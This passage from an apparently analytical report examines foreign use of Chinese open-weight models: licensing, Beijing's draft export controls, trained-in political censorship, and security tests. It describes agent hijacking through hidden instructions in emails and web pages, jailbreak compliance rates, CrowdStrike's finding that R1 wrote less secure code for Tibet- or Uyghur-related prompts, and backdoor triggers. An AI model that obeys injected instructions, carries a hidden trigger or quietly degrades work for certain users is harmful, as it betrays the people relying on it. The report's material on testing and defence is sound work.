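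K3's licence, which Moonshot published on Hugging Face, begins with the same broad permission but adds a condition for "Model as a Service" businesses, which it defines as those that let outsiders run or fine-tune a language model with "meaningful control" over it. If such a company and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million in any 12-month period, it "must enter into a separate agreement with Moonshot AI" before using K3 commercially. The threshold counts revenue from every part of the business, so a telecoms operator such as Telekom Malaysia would need an agreement to sell access to K3 even if the service itself earned almost nothing.

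Most of the adopters described earlier could avoid the contract. The licence exempts internal use, meaning use that gives third parties neither the model nor its outputs, so DoorDash could use K3 to check its programmers' code without asking permission. Airbnb could probably use K3 in its assistant for guests, because the contract requirement doesn't cover products that only build a model into particular features. But because Airbnb earns far more than $20 million a month, it would have to display "Kimi K3" prominently to its guests. Anysphere would have to do the same in Cursor if the product earned more than $20 million a month or had more than 100 million monthly users. Under those terms, Anysphere could not have kept quiet about its base model.

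Few organisations can take advantage of free internal use, because few can run K3 themselves. The files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Interconnected, more than the combined memory of eight Nvidia H200 chips. Most customers will rent the model from a host, and nearly every host is big enough to need Moonshot's agreement. Willison found seven hosts offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day Moonshot published the weights, most of them at Moonshot's own price. A host that owes Moonshot a share of its revenue has less room to undercut that price than it would under a permissive licence.

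The American government could also use sanctions or trade rules more easily against a revenue-sharing agreement with a Chinese company than against free downloads, because the agreement is plainly a business transaction. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that courts would let the government ban the use of freely downloaded weights, because a download might count as an exempt transfer of information.

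MiniMax went further with M2.7. According to BestHub, a site for software developers, the licence is labelled "MIT-style" but allows free use only for purposes such as personal research and learning. A company needs MiniMax's written permission before it can sell a product built on M2.7 or deploy a fine-tuned version. Programmers have argued about whether running the model privately to write code for an employer counts as commercial use.

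These terms seem to conflict with Hugging Face's August count, which found no large Chinese model limited to non-commercial use, unless licences that offer commercial permission on request were put in another category. About one in five models in the count had terms other than Apache 2.0 or MIT, including some of the models adopters most want. Adopters should read the licence for the exact version they download, because its terms may differ from those of the previous version.

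### Moonshot publishes its flagship and Alibaba doesn't

Moonshot first offers each new model only through its own services and publishes the weights soon afterwards. It waited 11 days with K3 and 12 with K3.1 Pro, whose weights have been on Hugging Face since 4 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The delay lets Moonshot sell the model alone while interest is highest. A delay this short matters little to foreign adopters, but one of six months would leave them a generation or two behind Moonshot's own customers.

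Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without publishing the weights, two to six weeks after Beijing proposed its export controls. Alibaba had already kept Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6-Plus closed, so the proposal probably doesn't explain the decision. More likely, Alibaba wants customers for its best model to use its cloud, while smaller free models attract developers. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, also keeps its main Doubao models closed.

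This division still leaves AI Singapore with base models, because in 2026 Alibaba was publishing Qwen models of the size AI Singapore uses. But it may not get a newer large Qwen model to distil from.

### What Beijing has proposed

In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai over the previous month to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Its three unnamed sources said the talks covered unreleased models, and two said they included both open and closed models. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence, according to the report, which The Straits Times carried as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect.

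That same month, Xi Jinping promised support for open-source models at Shanghai's AI conference and called for AI to be a "symphony of global collaboration" (quoted in Benzinga, 2026). A government can hold both positions if it wants most models released abroad and a few kept in China. Chinese legal scholars had been working out how to do that. In May, at a roundtable held by a division of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted to bar the release of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

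On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 more technologies. Of these, 23 are AI technologies, including large models, and the rest are for solar power and biomedicine. Exporters would need a licence for 26 of the 40 and could not export the other 14, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). The draft closely resembles Chen's proposal.

| | Chen's proposal, May 2026 | Ministries' draft, October 2026 |
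|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | A simple filing | Most AI technology stays free to export |
| Advanced models | Security assessment and export controls | A licence, with a simpler procedure for open source |
| The most sensitive | Normally no open release | A ban, for instance on models trained on "core data" |

Companies had to start registering certain technology transfers on the day of the announcement, before the rules were final. Within a week, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could release models openly and license them abroad. Public consultation closed on 15 November. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the registration rule as a temporary measure until the ministries issue final rules.

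Stan reports that the CCTV-linked account gave three thresholds for large models: more than 10^26 calculations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability among the world's top ten. Most adopters use models far below the first two. Training Qwen3-32B, for example, took about 7 × 10^24 calculations by the usual estimate, roughly a fourteenth of the training threshold. Kimi K3.1 Pro exceeds the second threshold, with about 3 trillion parameters, but Moonshot published its weights 19 days after registration began, so the draft hasn't stopped the release of a very large model.

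The top-ten threshold is unusual because a model can drop below it as newer ones appear. If officials refused a licence for a leading model, its developer might be able to publish the weights some months later, once ten others had passed it. The rule could therefore delay the release of the best models rather than prevent it. Its effect would depend heavily on whose ranking the officials used.

The rules on training data are harder for foreigners to plan around. The draft would ban exports of models of any size trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data". Chinese law uses both terms for information that bears on national security or the economy. Developers rarely publish their training data, so AI Singapore couldn't tell in advance whether the next small Qwen model would fall under these rules.

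The draft exempts access through APIs, websites and apps, even when the model behind them is restricted. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that Beijing wants more oversight when companies transfer the technology itself or deploy it on servers abroad. The rules could therefore push foreigners towards the developers' own services, which leave them most dependent.

The draft export controls are unlikely to halt open releases altogether. They exclude technology that is already public, promise easier licensing for open source, and came with an assurance that companies could carry on business "as usual". Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available to download in the week after the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The draft would restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities and ban technology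 for generating malicious code, so officials' treatment of later models with strong hacking skills will show how strictly they apply it.

### Is lasting dependence the aim?

The House Committee on Homeland Security and the China committee argue that Beijing wants foreigners to depend on Chinese models for the long term. They cite the State Council's call for "international influence" and researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Cheung and Wang quote Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor who expects countries that receive open models to "naturally accept" the technical standards and norms that come with them.

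This shows that influential people in China hope for such an outcome, but it is weaker evidence that companies are carrying out a plan. Professors in other countries also describe their country's exports as instruments of strategy, and a government can want international influence for prestige alone. The order of events also fits the commercial account better. Moonshot's first model was closed, as was Z.ai's flagship in 2024, and both companies published the weights of later models to win attention and customers. Kotasthane and colleagues find no evidence that the state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough, and think officials embraced open release after seeing how the world received it.

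Luong is more cautious than either side. In her paper for the congressional commission, she calls it "an open question" whether China chose its approach for strategic reasons or out of necessity, though Kotasthane and colleagues quote her as concluding that the approach is a "coherent doctrine". She argues that cheap open models help Chinese factories and robot makers use AI widely, which produces industrial data that American companies can't easily copy. China would gain that advantage even if no foreign customers came to depend on its models.

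Permissively licensed weights also do little to lock customers in, since anyone can keep them and switch hosts. Kotasthane and colleagues say that customers would be locked in only if rewriting software, retraining models and moving to other servers were expensive, and that few face such costs yet. The committees have a stronger case when they point to the newer licences and the talks about limiting access. Moonshot built an audience with free models and then asked the largest users to pay. Many software companies have done the same, but whether the motive was profit or policy may not matter to customers who have to pay.

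The motive for releasing weights helps predict whether releases will continue. A company that publishes weights to win customers will continue as long as it gains from doing so. A government seeking leverage would wait until customers couldn't leave and then restrict access. In August 2026, Kotasthane and colleagues expected gradual restrictions to begin in late 2028, after only a handful of China's many laboratories remained and foreign businesses had become dependent on Chinese clouds. The ministries published their draft two months later, before either condition was fully met. This timing suggests that officials cared at least as much about security as about leverage, since restricting exports early gives foreigners time to find other suppliers.

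Beijing's leverage from withholding models would depend on how long developers elsewhere took to replace them. Kotasthane and colleagues think China would mostly lose customers if that took a few months, but would gain real bargaining power if it took 12 to 18. They compare models with solar panels. China dominates that market but never restricted exports, whereas it did restrict exports of rare earths in 2025, when buyers had few other sources. Mid-sized models are more like solar panels, because Google and OpenAI already publish good substitutes. The comparison with rare earths fits the largest open-weight models better, since most are Chinese and an American company that needs one, as Anysphere did, has few alternatives.

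## What political restrictions and security weaknesses come with the weights?

Chinese developers train political restrictions into many of their models, which adopters get along with the weights. How strong the restrictions are depends on the model, the subject and the language of the question. Further training often removes only some of them, and one test of a Qwen-based SEA-LION model found propaganda in some languages but not in others. The weights can also have security weaknesses. American government testers found DeepSeek's 2025 models far easier to attack than American ones, although a model from Z.ai did much better in 2026. There is no verified evidence of hidden backdoors, but testing can't rule them out.

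### How content rules get into a model

China's 2023 rules for generative AI tell developers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. The rules cover training data as well as answers. Both have to stay within what the Party considers accurate, according to Colville, Yang and colleagues, in *Guided Intelligence*, a study by the China Media Project, a research group in Taipei. (Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency paid for the study.)

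A developer can start by leaving banned sources out of the training text, so the model never learns some facts or learns them mainly from state media. During post-training, the developer can train the model on approved answers to sensitive questions, which makes similar answers more likely. Both steps shape the weights, so they affect every copy of the model. The developer's app can also have a filter, a separate program that blocks some questions and answers. The filter stays on the developer's servers and isn't included when someone downloads the weights.

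Before offering a model to the public in China, a company must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The filing includes the company's rules for vetting data, the questions it used to test the model, and at least 10,000 sensitive keywords that trigger an incomplete answer. Sample test questions, apparently from a standards committee under the CAC, cover subjects few other countries would treat as AI safety, such as promoting democracy in Taiwan or exhibiting controversial art.

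Post-training seems to affect a model's political guidance more than the choice of training text does. Colville and colleagues found almost no political guidance in R1-Zero, an experimental version of DeepSeek's R1, and some of the strongest in R1-0528, the May 2025 update. DeepSeek made both from the same V3 base model, so the difference probably comes from the training it did afterwards.

Researchers have also seen a restriction operate without a filter. The American security company CrowdStrike ran R1's published weights for *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) and asked the model to write software for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. R1 refused 45 percent of the time, while Western models almost always complied. R1 would write a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, then reply only that it couldn't help.

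Choosing an American model doesn't entirely avoid the data problem. Waight (2026) argues that a state can influence models it doesn't regulate, because state-coordinated media end up in their training data. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that researchers got answers closer to Beijing's line from the American models GPT-4o and Claude Opus when they asked in Chinese instead of English. But American developers don't have to satisfy the CAC when deciding how their models should answer.

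### Why the app and the download can differ

Running a model without the website's filter doesn't always produce more candid answers. Colville and colleagues asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the same questions on the company's international website and in the version published on Hugging Face. The Hugging Face version stayed close to the Chinese government's line on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The website gave balanced answers to some of these questions and cited sources such as Human Rights Watch. On Xinjiang, the website began an answer based on international sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal, apparently because of a filter.

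The website version of Kimi could search the internet, which Colville and colleagues think explains its better answers. A ministry that ran Kimi offline would therefore get less balanced answers, unless it connected the model to good sources of its own.

### How much do the models hold back?

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused far more often, at rates of 30 to 60 percent compared with 0 to 3 percent for the others, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* from CEIAS, a Central European research institute. One of the Chinese models was Baidu's Ernie Bot, an online service, so a filter on the service may have caused some of the refusals.

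*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) gave ten models the same requests about China, a foreign country and a fictional one, to test whether refusals reflected general caution about topics such as protests. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse a request when it was about China. This difference also appeared among open-weight models, though the experiments couldn't fully separate the effects of the weights from those of filters. Chinese-developed models also refused more often when a request involved mobilising people, even peacefully and in support of the government.

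A low refusal rate shouldn't reassure adopters, because a model can answer every question and still mislead. *R1dacted* (2025) gave Alibaba's QwQ-32B 10,030 prompts on politically sensitive subjects, and the model clearly refused only 13. For *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), people reviewed 128 Chinese-language answers from four models. They found propaganda framing in 94 percent of Qwen's answers and 78 percent of DeepSeek's, while Z.ai's GLM was factually accurate. DeepSeek also made factual errors in 34 percent of its answers. These percentages are rough because they are based on only 32 answers per model, and the two studies used different questions.

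The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, measures how many Chinese Communist Party talking points a model's answers agree with. It reported in December 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26 percent of them, as many as R1-0528's, compared with 7 percent in English. It found very little agreement in Spanish or Arabic. These results seem milder than those of Colville and colleagues, but an average over many questions can hide strong bias on a few, such as those about Xinjiang.

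The amount of propaganda in a model's answers varies by language, and it isn't always highest in Chinese. In the China Media Project's tests, Qwen3 aggressively defended the government's actions in Xinjiang in English, but cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in Thai and Hindi. The older Qwen2.5 listed criticisms of China's international reputation in English, Malay and Vietnamese, but not in Thai or Hindi. An agency that serves Thai speakers therefore learns little from testing a model in English.

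How much the political restrictions matter depends on what the model is used for. Airbnb's summaries of support calls will rarely touch on Chinese politics, although even a booking site has to decide how to label Taipei. The subject will come up regularly in a school tutor, a news summariser or a general chatbot for citizens, and users may not know that they are using a Chinese model.

### Do the restrictions survive further training?

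Political restrictions often carry over, at least in part, to models built on Chinese weights. Abeja, a Japanese company that received 100 million yen in grants from the economy ministry to develop AI models, built one on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. When Colville and colleagues asked it in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it briefly listed the allegations alongside the Chinese government's denials. One answer described the model as developed by Alibaba Cloud and included the sentence, "I am inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government."

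Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, found that some Chinese models kept Chinese political positions after Japanese companies had retrained them. But Willison (2024) described an early test in which some models built on Qwen 2 seemed free of its restrictions.

Retraining may hide a restriction without removing it. The Malaysian company Zetrix built NurAI, a chatbot for Muslim users, on DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek's help. When testers asked in English about Taiwan's history "as its own country", NurAI gave a balanced answer. When they misspelled "its" as "it's", it replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. Zetrix may have trained the model on well-formed questions and left its response to unusual ones largely unchanged. In Malay and Indonesian, NurAI mentioned only positive points about China's international reputation. However, the testers used Zetrix's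 finished service, so they couldn't tell which behaviour came from DeepSeek's weights and which from Zetrix.

Adopters can have their own political reasons to restrict a model. K2-Think, which a university in the United Arab Emirates built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, refused to discuss abuses in UAE-run prisons in Yemen. Colville and colleagues compare its wording to Chinese government rhetoric, but a developer in the UAE might avoid the subject without any influence from Alibaba. Asking the original Qwen2.5 the same questions would help show whether the refusal came from the base model or was added in the UAE.

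#### Has anyone tested SEA-LION?

Colville and colleagues tested the Qwen-based version of SEA-LION v4 and found "dramatic inconsistencies" between languages, with propaganda in some but not others. They report this in one sentence, without naming the languages or the questions. The result is evidence that some restrictions survived AI Singapore's further training, but it doesn't show how often a user in Jakarta or Bangkok would encounter them.

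The cause is also unclear. Qwen3 already answered differently in different languages, so SEA-LION may have inherited the inconsistency. The testers also used a copy compressed to 8 bits, and they note that compression has sometimes brought back restrictions that developers had trained out of other Chinese models. AI Singapore could settle much of this by asking the original Qwen3-32B and its own versions of Qwen and Gemma the same political questions in all seven languages.

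Singapore's public tests of SEA-LION have covered other issues. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* describes a test of four models for cultural bias, including a SEA-LION version built on Google's Gemma 2 but not one built on Qwen.

#### Does distillation pass the restrictions on?

The evidence conflicts on whether distilled models inherit censorship. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that R1's censorship appears in several languages and passes to models distilled from it. A more recent experiment by CTGT, a San Francisco company, found the opposite, according to *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026). CTGT trained a new model for financial work on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for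 Uyghurs, but the new model answered that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

CTGT compared the models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. AI models from four American companies judged the answers. The experiment covered only one pair of models, and CTGT didn't establish why the censorship didn't carry over. One possible reason is the choice of training examples. Training a model on DeepSeek's financial calculations may expose it to few of DeepSeek's political answers, whereas training a general assistant would expose it to more.

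That offers little reassurance about SEA-LION v4.5, because the teacher model and the model trained on its outputs both came from Alibaba.

### What did CAISI find in its security tests?

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, alongside three models from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. It tested how well they resisted two attacks, jailbreaking and hijacking. In jailbreaking, a user words a request to get past the model's safeguards. In hijacking, an outsider hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. For example, a message to a hotel's booking agent from a supposed guest might contain an instruction to forward other guests' details.

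In the Stanford brief, Meinhardt and colleagues confuse CAISI's hijacking and jailbreaking results when they write that DeepSeek's models were "12 times more susceptible to jailbreaking attacks" than comparable American ones. CAISI's figure of 12 is for hijacking, as Remler (2026) correctly reports in *Red Lines*, written for a Washington think tank. For jailbreaking, CAISI reported that R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. That ratio is 11.75, so the brief's number is roughly right for jailbreaking, even though it comes from the hijacking test. Both results are for R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model.

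The distinction matters to adopters because hijacking can harm a company even when its users are honest. In CAISI's simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. A model that only drafts text for an employee to check could do much less damage.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the announcement to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The department wanted customers to choose American models, so independent tests would be useful. But CAISI described its methods, and its results for 2025 broadly agree with other testers' results.

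#### Later models

The 2025 results don't hold for all Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) reported that none of the public hijacking attacks CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI drew on 31 attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and used the best of them for each task. It then used software to develop new attacks aimed at each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these new attacks than other open-weight models did, but fewer than closed American models.

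Part of the remaining gap may come from safeguards outside the models. CAISI tested the closed American models with the safeguards their developers provide to customers, but tested the open-weight models as released, without added safeguards. A company that runs GLM-5.2 can add its own, but has to build and maintain them.

GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved exploiting software flaws. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than American models did. These weaknesses matter mainly because criminals might misuse the model, and they pose less risk to a bank that uses it to sort letters.

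CAISI has published less about models' political answers since 2025, and its GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on them. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Lutnick in August about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing these results, and asked whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. CAISI's preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 that summer, made with Britain's AI Security Institute, focused on hacking skills. CAISI based the model's overall score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

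Official test results can also come out too late to help. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the Commerce Department held back the results for months.

### Why did R1 write worse code for Tibet?

Besides the refusals, CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned certain political subjects. It gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied the description of the customer, for example "a financial institution" or an organisation "based in Tibet", which had no bearing on the programming. It ran each task five times with each of 121 descriptions, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

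Without any added description in the prompt, 19 percent of R1's answers contained vulnerable code, close to the 16 percent that Lawfare reports for a Western open model. The share rose to 27.2 percent when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, but it is closer to 43 percent. Each description produced 250 answers, so the number with vulnerable code rose from about 48 to 68.

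Chance would rarely produce a difference of 20 answers in a single comparison. But CrowdStrike made 120 comparisons, and the largest of many differences usually overstates the real effect. An AI model judged the code, and it agreed with a human expert on 91 percent of a sample of 85 answers. If political words in the code influenced the model's judgments, they could have exaggerated the effect.

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code on purpose. The company suggests that political training taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association affected the code it writes. Researchers call such a side effect emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to establish the cause.

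Sabotage would be a poor explanation for some of the results. A saboteur would want the program to work and the flaw to stay hidden, but in one case R1 wrote code that wouldn't run, which a programmer would notice at once.

A more ordinary explanation is that irrelevant details distract the model. CrowdStrike's comparison descriptions, which included American companies and the Islamic State, help test this. CrowdStrike reports significantly worse code when the descriptions mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, but it gives an exact rate only for the Tibetan control system. Without the other rates, readers can't tell how much worse the code was for politically sensitive descriptions than for other unusual ones.

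In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike repeatedly asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community. R1 produced working sites with no real login system, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. Its sites for a football fan club also had flaws, but much less serious ones. The Uyghur prompt combined several trigger words, so the test shows how bad the problem can get but doesn't measure how common it is.

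For most adopters the direct risk is probably small, because few mention a banned religious movement when instructing a coding tool. The risk is much larger for a Tibetan charity or a company in Taiwan. CrowdStrike also found similar and often stronger effects in a smaller R1 model that DeepSeek had made from Meta's Llama, so starting from an American model did not prevent the problem. CrowdStrike published no results for Kimi, on which Anysphere built its coding model.

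### Data exposure, weaknesses and backdoors

News reports often present three different risks as one. VentureBeat, for example, lists the CrowdStrike and CAISI findings together with an exposed DeepSeek database and flaws in the company's iPhone app. The database and the app are part of DeepSeek's own service, and an adopter that runs the weights itself uses neither.

| Risk | What it depends on | Evidence | Main protection |
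|---|---|---|---|
| User data reaches China | Who runs the servers | DeepSeek states that it stores its users' data in China | Use the adopter's own servers or a trusted host |
| The model makes unsafe mistakes or obeys an attacker | The model version and what it is allowed to do | CAISI and CrowdStrike measured weaknesses in DeepSeek models | Test the model and limit its access |
| Someone has hidden a backdoor in the model | A deliberate act by the developer or another supplier | None verified | Limit the damage a backdoor could do |

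Weights alone cannot open an internet connection, but the software that runs them can, particularly if the model works as an agent with access to email or the web. A hijacked agent might send confidential data to a criminal even if the adopter runs the model on its own servers. Local hosting therefore addresses the first risk in the table but not the second.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a model and that appears only after a particular trigger. For example, a coding model might write safe programs until it sees a certain company's name. CrowdStrike's result looks similar because certain words made the code worse, but nobody has shown that DeepSeek intended this.

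In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues found "no verified evidence" of deliberate backdoors in advanced AI systems. In July 2026, Albergotti wrote that fears of backdoors in Chinese models still lacked solid evidence. China's laws give reasonable grounds for concern, though they aren't evidence that a backdoor exists. Remler points out that the 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese organisations and citizens to cooperate with intelligence work, so a developer could find it hard to refuse a request from the state.

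### What can an adopter check?

CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks aren't enough. Its study and those of the other researchers suggest some practical steps:

1. Test the exact file the organisation will run, including any compression. If another company hosts the model, confirm which version it supplies. Colville and colleagues warn that OpenRouter can switch hosts without telling the user.
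2. Ask questions in every language the users speak, and include ordinary spelling mistakes.
3. Ask the same question about China and about another country. A difference between the answers points to a political restriction rather than general caution.
4. Start a new conversation for each question and repeat it many times, since a model's answers vary.
5. Put harmless hidden instructions in test emails and documents, and see whether the agent follows them.

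Many testers underestimate how many times they need to repeat a question. Colville and colleagues used three attempts when an answer looked doubtful, which is enough to find common propaganda but not a rare fault. If a model gives a seriously misleading answer to a question 1 percent of the time, three attempts have about a 3 percent chance of catching it. An adopter would need about 300 attempts for a 95 percent chance.

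Backdoors are much harder to find by testing because the tester doesn't know the trigger. A trigger of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 would have 125 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at a thousand tests a second would take almost 4,000 years. Testers can start with likely triggers, as CrowdStrike did with political subjects, but a clean result only makes a backdoor less likely. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the China committee warn that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave.

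Adopters can still limit what a faulty or compromised model can do. They can block the model's server from making outside connections, give an agent access only to the records it needs, and have a person approve payments. Programmers can review AI-written code before using it, as they should with code from any source. These precautions work against both hijacking and backdoors and are just as useful with an American model.

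## Could governments force adopters to give up Chinese models?

As of December 2026, American companies can legally download, modify and run Chinese open-weight models. Several governments have blocked DeepSeek's app or kept it off official devices, but those measures mainly cover DeepSeek's own service. Bills in Congress would ban Chinese models from federal systems and from software that contractors supply, which could force some adopters to switch. A ban on all use would be hard to enforce against individuals or for small models, but most large companies would probably obey it.

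### What the existing bans cover

Many of the bans date from early 2025, soon after R1 made DeepSeek's chatbot popular. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. South Korea's privacy regulator had the company suspend new downloads of its app for about two months. Neither measure affected people who ran the published weights on their own servers.

Other governments restricted their own staff's use of DeepSeek. Australia told federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from official systems, and Taiwan and the Czech Republic barred public bodies from using DeepSeek. An Australian agency that ran the weights itself would have to check whether "products" included a downloaded model. These measures targeted DeepSeek, so they gave agencies using Qwen no reason to stop.

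In the United States, the defence law that Congress passed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems. Civilian agencies have had more freedom. In September 2026 Reuters found that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a later Reuters story. By then, the FBI had accused the model's developer of copying Anthropic's technology. According to the same story, American officials had "stopped short" of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies as of mid-November.

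### What Congress might require

The House committees that investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere made 12 recommendations in November 2026. The recommendations are not binding, but some overlap with bills that members of Congress had already introduced.

| Recommendation | Possible effect on an adopter | Related bill or rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver | Contractors would have to replace them | Two bills, neither of them law by mid-October |
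| Bar them from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure | A power company might have to replace a model that helps run its grid | No rule in force |
| Set a provenance standard and an AI bill of materials | Suppliers would have to name their base models | Officials have discussed a disclosure rule |
| Build an American open-weight programme | More American models to choose from | A bill that advanced in September |

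Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act on 1 October. The bill would stop federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern", and from buying software built on them (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Agencies would also have to remove such models from systems they already run. The bill has limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

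The Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 applies only to the Pentagon but covers more models. Section 1651 names ten companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, which develops the GLM models and calls itself Z.ai abroad. It also covers "derivative models", which developers have substantially derived from those companies' models by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. Under that definition, the Pentagon couldn't use Composer 2 or the Qwen versions of SEA-LION. Congress usually passes its defence bill in December, so section 1651 may have the best chance of becoming law soon, although negotiators often drop provisions from the final text.

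A procurement rule can cover only a contractor's government work or its whole business. The committees propose to bar Chinese models from "contract work", so a company could still use them in the rest of its business. Congress was stricter with Huawei, passing a 2018 law that stops agencies from dealing with companies that rely on Huawei equipment, even in operations unrelated to the government. Under a similar rule for AI, a company would have to give up Chinese models to keep its federal customers.

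The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed a milder measure, which would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped to discourage use without imposing a new restriction that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear in November whether the idea had much support. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models", though its chief executive said in 2025 that it was "relying a lot" on Qwen.

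Lawmakers are also trying to give companies an alternative. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In October the American start-up Reflection AI, in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. If such models prove good enough, a ban on Chinese ones would do adopters less harm, but it would also be less necessary.

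### The distillation advisory

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of large-scale distillation from American models. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok since 2024, in breach of the American developers' terms of use.

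The agencies object to developers evading access limits to copy a competitor's model on an industrial scale, not to distillation in general, which developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. They say Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 to improve Qwen at customer service, among other things. These details come from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which notes that the agencies infer that the Chinese government is aware of the copying but present no direct evidence.

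The allegations apply more to some versions of a model than to others. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after the first Qwen3 models, so its outputs can't have shaped the Qwen3-32B that AI Singapore used. The agencies link DeepSeek's campaign to V3 and R1. Most of the American models that SecureWorld lists as targets came out after both, so they could only have contributed to later DeepSeek versions, but some of the listed GPT-4 models are old enough to have influenced V3 and R1.

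Distillation may also explain less of the Chinese developers' progress than the advisory implies. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. Ball's view is somewhat more credible because OpenAI is among the alleged victims. The researcher Nathan Lambert also thought people overstated the effect of distillation.

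China's commerce ministry had rejected such accusations on 27 July, before the advisory, when American officials were threatening an investigation and sanctions. According to Global Times, a spokesperson said the threats had no factual or legal basis and that China would take "all necessary measures" to protect its interests. This general denial didn't address the model-by-model claims the agencies later made.

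American developers have started to make it harder for outsiders to extract material from their models. Anthropic said in October that new safeguards had cut by 90 to 99 percent the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. If Chinese developers did rely heavily on such material, their next models may improve more slowly. The dispute would then affect adopters even if no government restricted them.

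### Does any legal risk pass to users?

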